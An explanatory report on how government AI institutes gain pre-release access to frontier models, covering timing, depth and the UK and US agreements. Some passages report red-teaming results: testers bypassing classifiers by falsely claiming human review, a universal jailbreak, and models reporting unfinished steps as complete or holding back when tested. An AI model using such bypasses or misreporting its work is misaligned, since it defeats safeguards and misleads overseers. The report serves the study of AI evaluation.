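# Unequal Access to Frontier AI Developers among Government AI Institutes

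## Government AI institutes and the argument about who gets early access

A government AI institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models or studies the risks they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and more than a dozen governments have since set one up or given the job to an existing office. The models these institutes most want to examine come from a few frontier developers, companies whose AI models are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of these companies are American, and they largely decide which governments get access to a new model before its release.

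One political explanation of those choices is that the United States and Britain got early access to new models because they host developers and have influence with them, and that this access split the international network of institutes into two tiers. This explanation combines several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

### What an institute does

Araujo, Fort and Guest studied the British, American and Japanese institutes in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Testing is central to their work. Early British tests checked whether a model could help with a cyberattack, supply expert knowledge of chemistry or biology that could be used for harm, or carry out a series of actions on its own in ways people would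 struggle to control. They also checked whether users could get round the model's safeguards. Institutes also do safety research, write guidance that may become standards, and share findings with each other. The mix varies a good deal, and Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development itself and planned to draw on evaluations from abroad.

Universities and private laboratories could do much of this work. But some tests involve national security, and *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) points out that only government bodies with the authority to handle sensitive information may be able to run them.

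Testing a model before release is a different business from testing one already on sale. Once a model is on the market, any institute can open an account and start probing. Before release there is no account to open. The model sits on the developer's own systems, and an outsider gets in only if the developer agrees. Pre-deployment access is the usual term for this: use of a model for testing before its developer releases it to customers or the public. (How much of the model the tester can see is a further matter.)

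Findings are also more useful before a model is released. According to the think tank CEPA, the British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before release. If the institute had found them a month after release, anyone else could have found them in the meantime.

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the institutes with the American agency that crash-tests new cars and gives them star ratings. Manufacturers mostly volunteer for the ratings because safety helps sell cars. The comparison helps explain why an AI company might cooperate with an institute, but it is less useful for understanding access, since anyone with the money can buy a car to test.

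Early access is also easy to overrate. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, warns against assuming that it is inherently better. Developers concede that many of their pre-release tests use harmless substitutes for the dangerous task, and that results vary with the software around the model. A good test score doesn't establish that a model would be useful in a real operation.

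Access is mostly voluntary because legislators have given few institutes the power to demand it. Developers also have reasons to agree. Araujo and colleagues thought that being part of government had probably helped institutes negotiate, because a company that refuses a voluntary request risks tougher enforcement later. CSIS expected that companies could advertise to customers that they had passed an institute's tests, and noted that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed a letter in October 2024 urging Congress to give the American institute a basis in law. When cooperation becomes regular, an institute and a developer may sign a standing agreement under which the developer expects to share successive models.

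The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act and can require information from developers and evaluate their models. The US government only asks for access, at least on paper. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes an executive order, signed by President Trump in June 2026, under which developers may voluntarily let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release. RUSI was sceptical of the word "voluntary", since a government can also order a company to provide what it has been offering freely.

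Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warned that a developer might stop sharing confidential information with an institute that passed it on. An institute whose early access depends on a developer's goodwill therefore has a reason not to tell its foreign counterparts what it learns, even when it would like to help them.

### The first institutes and the Network

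The British government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in funding. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart opened as the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. This report uses "the UK institute" and "the US centre" for the two bodies throughout, regardless of their names at the time.

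Other governments followed quickly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of institutes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. According to CSIS, their statement of intent set no specific goals, but suggested that members might coordinate research, share resources and information, and exchange or jointly develop evaluations. None of this promised members early access to any developer's models.

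The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The US Department of Commerce announced that the United States would be its first chair. According to NIST, the agenda covered the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models) and risk assessment for advanced systems. The mission statement, reproduced in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, describes the Network as a forum for technical expertise. Kenya had joined by the launch, and Germany and Italy took part only through the EU, so the Network had ten members.

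The institutes started with very different resources. Most of the early budget figures in the table come from Araujo and colleagues and from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 survey by the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

| Founding member | Body | Start | Early budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | £100 million |
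| United States | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Unclear |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | May 2024, in its new role | S$50 million setup grant from 2022 |
| European Union | AI Office | May 2024 | €46.5 million for setup |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
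| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Tentatively 10–20 billion won a year |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | January 2025 | Unclear |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |
| Kenya | No details on joining | – | – |

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK institute became its coordinator.

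The Network has had very little formal structure, and any tiers it began with were unwritten. Shortly before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) observed in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the Network had no formal procedure for determining eligibility or making decisions, and was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single body.

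### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the political explanation runs:

1. Access to models before release has been unequal among government AI institutes.
2. The inequality follows where frontier developers have their bases.
3. Hosting and political weight caused it, rather than skill, money or trust.
4. It divided the Network into two tiers.

No single author appears to have made the whole argument, though Thurnherr comes closest. She called the UK and US institutes privileged because they share a jurisdiction with frontier companies and so have more direct access to information. She also advised them not to extend pre-deployment access to the Network, at least for now. But she said the UK institute's capacity and experience compound the effect of location, and she was advising the two institutes on what to share rather than explaining how a division arose. Other writers supply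 the rest of the argument, and several of them favour other explanations.

Several writers say that government AI institutes have unequal access to frontier developers, but they differ on which countries are favored. Thurnherr put both Britain and the United States in the favored group. CEPA reported that when Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the UK institute was the only body outside the United States that got to assess its safety. RUSI, writing about the American order of June 2026, described those excluded as "all countries other than the US", which includes Britain. A claim of unequal access therefore needs to give a date and name a model before anyone can check it.

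A record of other institutes testing unreleased models on similar terms, with comparable time and depth, would be evidence against the premise. The Centre for Future Generations said Singapore had red-teamed a frontier model (deliberately attacked it to find its weaknesses) by September 2024. This is relevant only if the model was unreleased at the time.

Thurnherr is also the main source on location, but her term "same jurisdiction" covers two situations that may not be equally useful to an institute. A country can host a frontier developer's headquarters or a major research base. Only the headquarters makes a country's government the home government, the one with legal authority over the company's main operations. The United States is the home government for OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain's case rests largely on Google DeepMind, which works from London but belongs to an American company.

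The premise would be weaker if a country that hosts no developer got early access, or if developers left out a country that hosts one. One or two such cases would not refute it, but the evidence for it is also limited. Two of the ten founding members have early access, so almost anything those two have in common will seem to explain it, including the fact that they started first.

The writers disagree about the cause. The premise depends on leverage, a government's ability to change a developer's decision by doing, offering or withholding something. Araujo and colleagues made a version of the point when they suggested that companies cooperate partly from fear of enforcement, but they were explaining why a government body does better than a private one, not why one government does better than another. RUSI's remark about commands is more relevant. Brookings, an American think tank, likewise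 warned countries that rely on foreign models that governments can restrict access and pressure companies.

None of these authors rules out skill, money or trust as explanations for unequal access, and others put those first. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the UK institute because it did the best work, though the think tank called this anecdotal and companies would say so in any case. CEPA credited the institute's hiring from DeepMind and other leading laboratories with helping to build trust with the companies. It also quoted Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, as pointing to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. Variengien and Martinet noted that some countries lack the money or expertise to evaluate the latest systems at all.

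Bradley also described the partnership with the US government as resting on Britain's place in Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance. It is hard to say which side of the argument this supports, because an intelligence alliance involves both political weight and trust. One could test whether the alliance helps a country get early access by checking whether Canada and Australia, which belong to both Five Eyes and the Network, have any.

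The strongest evidence against the premise would be an institute with strong staff and no developer at home that won early access on the quality of its work. A developer that turned an institute away for a reason unconnected with location, such as the institute's power to impose fines, would also count against it. In at least one case, budgets support the premise. The US centre started with $10 million and about a dozen staff, yet by autumn 2024 its director, Elizabeth Kelly, told CSIS that every leading developer had committed to work with it on tests. Money explains that poorly, but it could still explain British access well, since the two countries may have gained access for different reasons.

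The sources are weakest on whether the institutes form two tiers. Adan and colleagues proposed a tiered structure that the Network lacked, with core, associate and observer members and permanent seats in a secretariat that would probably go to Britain and the United States. Their proposal sorted countries mainly by how developed their institutes were. Araujo and colleagues predicted a division of labour, with Britain and the United States "upstream", creating tests, and Japan, and perhaps the EU and Canada, "downstream". They attributed the weaker position of the EU and Canada to resources and talent as well as access to companies. Thurnherr's advice to withhold early access would preserve a divide between tiers if one existed.

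A two-tier network here means one with a stable division between members that get early access and members that do not. If members move between the two groups, or if Britain loses early access and later regains it, the division is not very stable. It would also be odd to call the Network itself divided if its members mostly work together on tasks for which early access makes no difference, such as joint tests of models already on the market.

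## What access to a frontier model means

Two institutes can both claim access to a model when one has had a chat window for three days and the other has spent three months attacking unprotected versions with the developer's help. Comparing them takes at least five dimensions:

- Timing: whether the institute gets the model before or after release, and by how many days.
- Depth: how much of the model, its safeguards and the developer's internal records the institute can see or change.
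- Coverage: whether the institute gets every major model or only some.
- Security of tenure: how far the institute can count on getting the next model, and who can take access away.
- Effect: whether the institute may publish what it finds, and whether the developer must respond.

### Timing

An institute needs time to run its tests, and the developer then needs time to act on the results. The UK institute set out how long its tests take in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before its 2025 name change. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If they turn up something worrying, the institute moves to a one-to-two-week standard round with more manual work and some expert attacks. The heaviest round, which includes full expert red-teaming and sometimes trials of whether people do better at a task with the model's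 help, can take several weeks. An institute with five days' notice can therefore run light tests but has little chance of following up on anything worrying they find.

The UK institute saves some time by writing and approving its experiments, and even drafting its reports, before a model arrives. It also considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the one the developer plans to release, but said the definition of "similar enough" was still an open question. Two institutes that each had 14 days of access may not have tested the same thing.

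Sometimes an institute gets no access to a model before its release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, an article on the technology news site eWeek, reports that Anthropic did not give the UK institute early access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

How much a late start matters depends on the flaw. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the US centre early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The centre later attacked the released version and found two flaws that could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A developer can fix a product on its own servers that quickly, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

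### Depth

A tester using the ordinary interface sends prompts and reads the answers. If the model gives dangerous help, the tester has found a problem with the product. A refusal is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or the safeguards may be blocking it.

Testers can tell those two possibilities apart when the safeguards are reduced. Developers can provide "helpful-only" versions, which answer requests that the public version would refuse. The UK institute considers these versions essential for measuring what a model can do. OpenAI gave them to the institute and switched off selected protections so that testers could examine parts of the system separately. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers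 could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against stronger defences.

Testing with safeguards off can also exaggerate the danger, so an institute needs the normal version too. OpenAI disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts while the UK institute was testing. By the end, finding an attack that beat all the defences set off many warnings, and OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

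Access can also include reasoning text, the intermediate steps that many models write out before answering. These steps can show how a model reached an answer, or that it recognised a test and held back. OpenAI reported sharing the reasoning of its safety monitors, which are models separate from ChatGPT that watch for misuse. This reasoning helps a tester work out why a monitor let a harmful request through, and OpenAI said it made weaknesses quicker to find.

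Classifiers are programs that screen requests and answers for harmful content. An ordinary user learns only whether the classifier blocked something. Anthropic gave testers the underlying scores, so they could see whether a change to an attack brought it closer to succeeding. The testers found that they could bypass the classifiers entirely by falsely claiming that human review had taken place. They also found a universal jailbreak, a general method for defeating the safeguards, that was serious enough for Anthropic to restructure its defences instead of fixing the single flaw. Anthropic did not say which of these discoveries, if any, depended on the scores.

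Internal documents help testers decide where to look. Anthropic shared details of its safeguard design, known vulnerabilities and specific lists of prohibited requests, and said this meant testers did not have to search blindly. OpenAI shared its internal policy on biological misuse. A tester who has read the policy can tell a failed safeguard from an answer the developer meant to allow. The UK institute also asks for developers' own test results so it can compare them with its own.

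The UK institute wants deeper access that would let it fine-tune models, which means training them further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting alone misses. Neither company reported handing over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the institutes received training data, but neither company mentioned any in its account.

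An institute can have deep access in some respects and shallow access in others. For example, it could use a helpful-only version of a model through an ordinary chat window and never see the model's reasoning. The UK and US institutes may also have had different depths of access with the same company. OpenAI's list of special access concerns only the UK institute, and its account of the US centre's work is mostly about ChatGPT Agent, though the US centre may have had more access than OpenAI described.

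### Why developers limit depth

Deeper access also makes theft and leaks easier. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI report that Google supported, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to map these risks across three levels of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning, more documentation and a partial view of the model's internals. White-box access includes the weights, training data and full development records.

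Their Access–Risk Matrix compares types of access with types of security risk. A "high" rating means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps significantly, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. Part of the matrix looks like this:

| Type of access | Model theft | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
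| Sending queries | Medium | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium |
| Seeing evaluation data and results | – | Medium | High |

Even sending queries carries some risk of theft, since a competitor can train a copy on the model's answers. Overall, the authors rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous type of access. Unfortunately, the matrix has no row for helpful-only versions, which both developers discussed prominently in their accounts.

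The ratings are expert judgements based on three workshops, consultations and published research. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. They limited the work to evaluation companies and independent researchers, so it applies only loosely to government institutes.

Still, the matrix helps explain why trust might affect access, because a developer may doubt that an institute can keep its secrets. The UK institute reported that it regularly tries to break into its own systems, uses code names for developers and for each pre-release test, and keeps named lists of staff with access. A new institute with a small budget might struggle to match that. If a developer turned it away, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the reason was security or politics.

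### Coverage and security of tenure

Hurel and colleagues say the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. This is a large number, but we can't tell from it how many of the models were unreleased at the time or how many major models the institute missed. Comparing institutes by a simple count can mislead, because missing one model can matter a lot if it is the most capable.

Coverage also includes updates. The UK institute wants to test a model again when its developer adds web search or other tools, because a model can become more capable without getting a new name. Coverage can also vary by subject. According to OpenAI, British and American testers both had access to ChatGPT Agent, but the British worked on biological misuse and the Americans on the agent's security.

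Tenure is whether an institute can expect access to the next model. Access given as a one-off favour ends with the test. A standing agreement creates an expectation of more, and an official announcing the American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI called them "just the start" in NIST's statement. But both companies describe the work as voluntary, which suggests that they could stop. A legal right is more secure because the developer can't withdraw it. The EU's AI Act provides one, with enforcement, including access to models, due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer's home government may also be able to stop it from sharing with a foreign institute, even if the two have signed an agreement.

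An institute can lose its login after every test and still have secure tenure, meaning it is confident of getting access to the next model. Hurel and colleagues recommend login details that expire automatically and contracts with an end date.

Repeated access also makes testers better at their work. OpenAI said that ongoing collaboration can produce more than one-off tests before release do, and Anthropic said that such collaboration lets outside teams learn a system well enough to find more complex flaws. This makes skill and access hard to separate as causes. If an institute got access early and became skilled partly as a result, its skill in 2026 can't explain why developers first gave it access.

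### Effect

Institutes have been able to publish some results. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarizes a joint British and American test and links to a longer technical report. The institutes also have their own reasons for withholding information. The British institute doesn't want to reveal its full testing methods to developers and would like guarantees that they won't record its tests.

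There is fairly good evidence that developers respond to institutes' reports. OpenAI says some of the UK institute's reports on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 led to product fixes, and others to changes in policy enforcement or further training of its classifiers. CEPA reported that every flaw was fixed before GPT-5's release, but OpenAI did not claim this.

Neither company mentions any duty to respond to the institutes' findings. When the US centre signed its first agreements, NIST said the centre planned to give the companies feedback on "potential safety improvements", but a company can ignore feedback. The companies also chose which examples to publish and had little reason to include findings they had decided not to act on. NIST credited the US centre's work with concrete security improvements but referred readers to the companies' posts for details, so its statement adds little independent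 confirmation.

Testing can be useful even if the developer does nothing in response to the results. The UK institute says it works with developers to inform governments about AI's risks as well as to strengthen safeguards. A government that knows a model is good at finding software flaws can tell hospitals to update their systems, if its agreement with the developer lets it share the warning.

### What the EU's Code of Practice promises evaluators

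The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out some of these terms for general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk, which roughly means the most capable ones. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The Code requires developers to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), these evaluators should get adequate access, which can include a model's internal activity, its reasoning text and the versions with the fewest safety protections. On paper, this is more access than OpenAI or Anthropic described, at least to the model's internals. But Hurel and colleagues point out that the Code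 doesn't define how much access is appropriate, so a developer and an evaluator could interpret the requirement very differently.

A developer is exempt from using outside evaluators if it makes reasonable efforts and can't find any, or if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify for the second exemption, the developer must foresee no materially different route to serious harm and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't add to the risk. A new frontier model would usually not qualify, since developers build new models to outperform old ones. The exemption for failing to find an evaluator looks easier to use, especially while qualified evaluators are scarce.

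The Code's definition of independence excludes evaluators that depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and a government institute could meet that condition. But developers only have to find an evaluator and don't have to admit any particular one, so the Canadian or Japanese institute can't use these terms to demand access to a model. Developers, not evaluators, also control the promised publication. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers publish summaries of their own model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may cut material to protect their safeguards or commercial secrets.

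### Three institutes, one model

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. Institute A gets it two weeks early with the safeguards on. Institute B gets it on release day with the safeguards off. Institute C has signed a memorandum with the developer but has not been given the model.

| Dimension | Institute A | Institute B | Institute C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 14 days early | Release day | No model |
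| Depth | Safeguards on | Safeguards off | None |
| Coverage | One model | One model | None so far |
| Security of tenure | Unknown | Unknown | Written, but perhaps not binding |
| Effect | Changes possible before launch | Changes possible only after launch | No findings |

Suppose the model knows how to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure, but its safeguards make it refuse to explain it when A asks. A can try to break the safeguards, but on the UK institute's timetable, two weeks is enough only for light tests and perhaps a standard round. A may well report that the safeguards held without learning that the model knows the procedure.

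B asks the same question and gets the instructions. The public version is already on sale, so B can compare the two versions and tell its government how much depends on the safeguards. B has learned more than A about the danger, but the developer's customers already have the model. C has learned nothing about this model, and its memorandum could lead to access to every future model or to none.

A has the earliest access, B has the deepest, and only C has anything in writing about future access, so calling one of them "privileged" is not very informative. A government that wants problems fixed before launch should prefer A's terms, while one that wants to know how dangerous a model could be should prefer B's. The claim that Britain and the United States have been favoured is mainly about timing, and someone who checked it by release dates alone would rank A above B. Anyone making such a claim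 needs to specify the dimension of access, the model and the date.

### Access for evaluation and access for use

Access can also mean that a bank uses a restricted model to search its own software for flaws. This is sometimes the same model an institute is testing, but the bank is examining its own systems rather than the model. It needs a model that won't refuse security work and enough use of it to check a great deal of code, but it doesn't need classifier scores or a copy two weeks before launch.

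Developers have set up separate programmes for trusted users. Hurel and colleagues describe OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets security researchers and lets them use more permissive models for defensive work. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI says it wants to broaden access to defensive tools for trusted users across society. eWeek reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was open only to selected American organisations through such programmes.

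The two kinds of access can overlap. The US centre used ChatGPT Agent to help find flaws in ChatGPT Agent itself. A national cyber agency that scans government networks with a restricted model will also learn how good the model is at finding flaws, but not necessarily whether it can help with biological weapons or how well its safeguards hold up.

A list of approved users is therefore poor evidence of which institutes can evaluate models. The UK institute could test a model that no British bank is allowed to use, and even when a British bank does use a model, the institute may never have seen it with its safeguards off.

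## How the American and British institutes gained early access

Sunak announced early access to frontier models in June 2023, but a year passed before a developer named a model that the UK institute had tested before release. The table separates promises and agreements from tests. It is incomplete because the institutes have not named every model they tested.

| Date | Promise or agreement | Model tested before public release |
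|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Three developers promise Britain "early or priority access" | – |
| November 2023 | Governments and developers back testing at Bletchley Park | – |
| By early 2024 | – | One unnamed model, by the UK institute |
| April 2024 | Britain and the United States sign a memorandum | – |
| June 2024 | – | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by the UK institute |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign with the US centre | – |
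| October 2024 | – | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by both |
| December 2024 | – | OpenAI's o1, by both |
| 2025 | – | ChatGPT Agent, by the US centre; GPT-5, by the UK institute |
| April 2026 | – | Claude Mythos Preview, by the UK institute |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign with the US centre | – |

### The promises of 2023

The UK institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the executives, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026, reprinted from the New York Times). He announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June 2023 that the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

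The promise of early or priority access was vague, because priority access could mean only getting a model ahead of other customers once it was already on sale. Sunak gave no dates and named no models. He also had almost nobody to do the testing. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the new taskforce, wrote in the UK institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the responsible department had one AI researcher when he arrived that month. Britain was doing hardly any testing, so the companies can't have made their promise because its testing was good.

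At the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November, Sunak said that "like-minded governments and AI companies" had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the "privileged access" Britain already had.

The written text is weaker. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies that "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. It says testing should happen before and after deployment, but it doesn't commit any company to handing over a model or set a minimum time for testing one.

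In the statement, the governments at Bletchley also accepted unequal roles, based partly on where developers were and partly on what each government could do. Each government would play an increasing role in ensuring that outsiders tested the models "developed within their countries", working where appropriate with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Read literally, this made the American government responsible for arranging tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, with Britain joining in as a capable ally. Countries where a developer planned to deploy a model could expect to receive the results if sharing them was safe.

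Press accounts sometimes confuse this statement with the Bletchley Declaration, a broader text on AI risk that 28 countries signed. Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*, for example, lists China among the backers of voluntary testing. China signed the Declaration but isn't listed in the testing statement.

In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, published the same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they looked forward to working with the institute, but neither mentioned unreleased models.

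### The shortfall of April 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK institute access to their latest models before release. Only Google DeepMind, the only one of the four based in London, had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without first letting the institute test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

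Testing before launch is difficult partly because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so testers either work on an early version or delay the final one. Even the UK institute's standard testing round of one to two weeks is a long time to hold back a finished product while competitors release theirs.

Whether the companies broke a promise depends on what they had promised, and accounts differ. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* described the missing access as "agreed", while *Safety first?*, a critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it "requested". The Bletchley statement supports "requested", because it did not commit any company to hand over anything. Sunak's June speech comes closer to supporting "agreed" for OpenAI and Anthropic, but he did not name Meta in it.

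In the UK institute's own account, given in May, Hogarth wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and that the leading companies were showing "real engagement" with its work. He didn't name the model or its developer. His account is compatible with Politico's, since the institute would have had one model to test if Google DeepMind were the only company cooperating.

The institute's first published results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024), needed nobody's permission because they covered five models already in public use. According to Computer Weekly, several showed PhD-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and the models could handle basic to intermediate cybersecurity challenges. They failed at longer tasks because they didn't correct their early mistakes, and they sometimes reported steps as complete when they weren't. All five were highly vulnerable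 to basic jailbreaks, and some gave harmful answers without any attack. The institute declined to name the models.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also complained that even when developers granted access, testers could usually only send prompts through a programming interface and could not examine the training data. Access has deepened since then, with OpenAI and Anthropic providing helpful-only models and classifier scores. Information about training may be an exception. The Times reported in 2026 that the institute's researchers were still not told how developers trained the leading models, but this is hard to reconcile with CyberScoop's report that they had received training data.

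### The memorandum and the first named model

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024 that committed their institutes to work "interoperably" on testing, standards and research, meaning roughly that each could use the other's work. No developer was a party to the memorandum, so it couldn't by itself give either institute access to a model. It gave the two institutes a way to share what they learned once one of them had access.

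The two institutes used their memorandum within about two months. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the UK institute tested a near-final version of that model before its release in June, then shared the results with the US institute under the memorandum. Anthropic is an American company, so if early access simply followed legal authority over a developer, one would expect the US institute to have shared results with the UK institute instead.

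It is less clear how much the UK institute could see. Anthropic's staff used internal research techniques to get round the model's refusals, but the addendum doesn't mention giving the UK institute those techniques or a helpful-only version of the model.

### The American agreements of August 2024

The US centre announced its own memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a framework under which each company gives the centre access to its "major new models" before and after release. The agreements also cover joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

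These agreements were firmer than anything in the Bletchley statement because each company had signed with a particular institute, and the words "major new models" suggested access to a series of models. But NIST's announcement didn't define "major" or say how many days before release the centre would get a model. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that such memoranda are not legally binding.

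According to the announcement, the US centre also planned to prepare its feedback to the companies "in close collaboration" with the UK institute. British testers could therefore benefit from American agreements that their own government hadn't signed.

### The joint tests of late 2024

Less than eight weeks later, the institutes ran their first joint test, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to their joint summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they ran separate but complementary tests in four areas: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. They gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October.

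The institutes asked the model questions with known answers and gave it tasks to complete with software tools. Scientists also watched it work, and specialists tried to jailbreak it. The institutes compared it with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges, share solved | US centre | 32.5% | 35% |
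| Apprentice-level cybersecurity challenges, share solved | UK institute | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human result | US centre | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks, success rate | UK institute | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks, success rate | UK institute | 47% | 35% |

The two cybersecurity results conflict, but the American gap is only one challenge out of 40, with 13 solved (32.5%) versus 14 (35%). The institutes warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

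In biology, only the US centre published results. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, the model scored about the same as the comparison models and, in most cases, well below human experts. When testers gave it access to bioinformatics software, its scores rose and sometimes passed the experts'. This is a good reason to test a model both with and without tools, since its users will have tools too.

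Publicly available jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most of the American tests. The UK institute could routinely bypass the safeguards with a mixture of public and private methods. Both institutes said this matched earlier research on other models. Their summary doesn't mention any change Anthropic made in response.

The summary says only that the testers had "a limited period", and it calls the findings preliminary partly for that reason. Because it doesn't give the number of days, outsiders can't tell whether the testers had time for anything like the several weeks of expert work in the UK institute's most intensive round of testing. The institutes published on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

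The two institutes jointly tested a second model, OpenAI's o1, in December. NIST again describes "a limited period of pre-deployment access" and says the developer received the findings before release. This time the tests covered biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, but not safeguards.

In the Sonnet tests, the US centre relied on publicly available material for cybersecurity, AI development and jailbreaks. The UK institute had written 32 of its 47 cybersecurity challenges itself, and it also had private software tasks and private jailbreaks. Private tests are useful because a model can't have seen the answers during training. They also give a developer a reason to involve British testers, because it can run public tests itself.

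*UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the UK institute had tested 16 models by November 2024, including models already on the market. Officials said that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". The officials had an interest in saying so, but they also admitted that promised legislation would make it easier to work with more companies, which suggests that reputation alone had not brought in every company they wanted.

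### What Britain did to gain entry

Between the June 2023 promise and the joint tests, the British government took several steps that made its institute more useful to developers, or at least easier to work with.

The British institute hired technical experts. In June 2023 the department had one AI researcher, who by May 2024 had more than 30 technical colleagues at the institute. The research directors included Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal. By 2026 the institute had about 100 staff, including former employees of OpenAI and Google. Many of the staff had turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for jobs that, except for senior leaders, pay up to £145,000 a year. People who have worked at a developer know what an outside tester could reasonably ask for, and probably know whom to ask.

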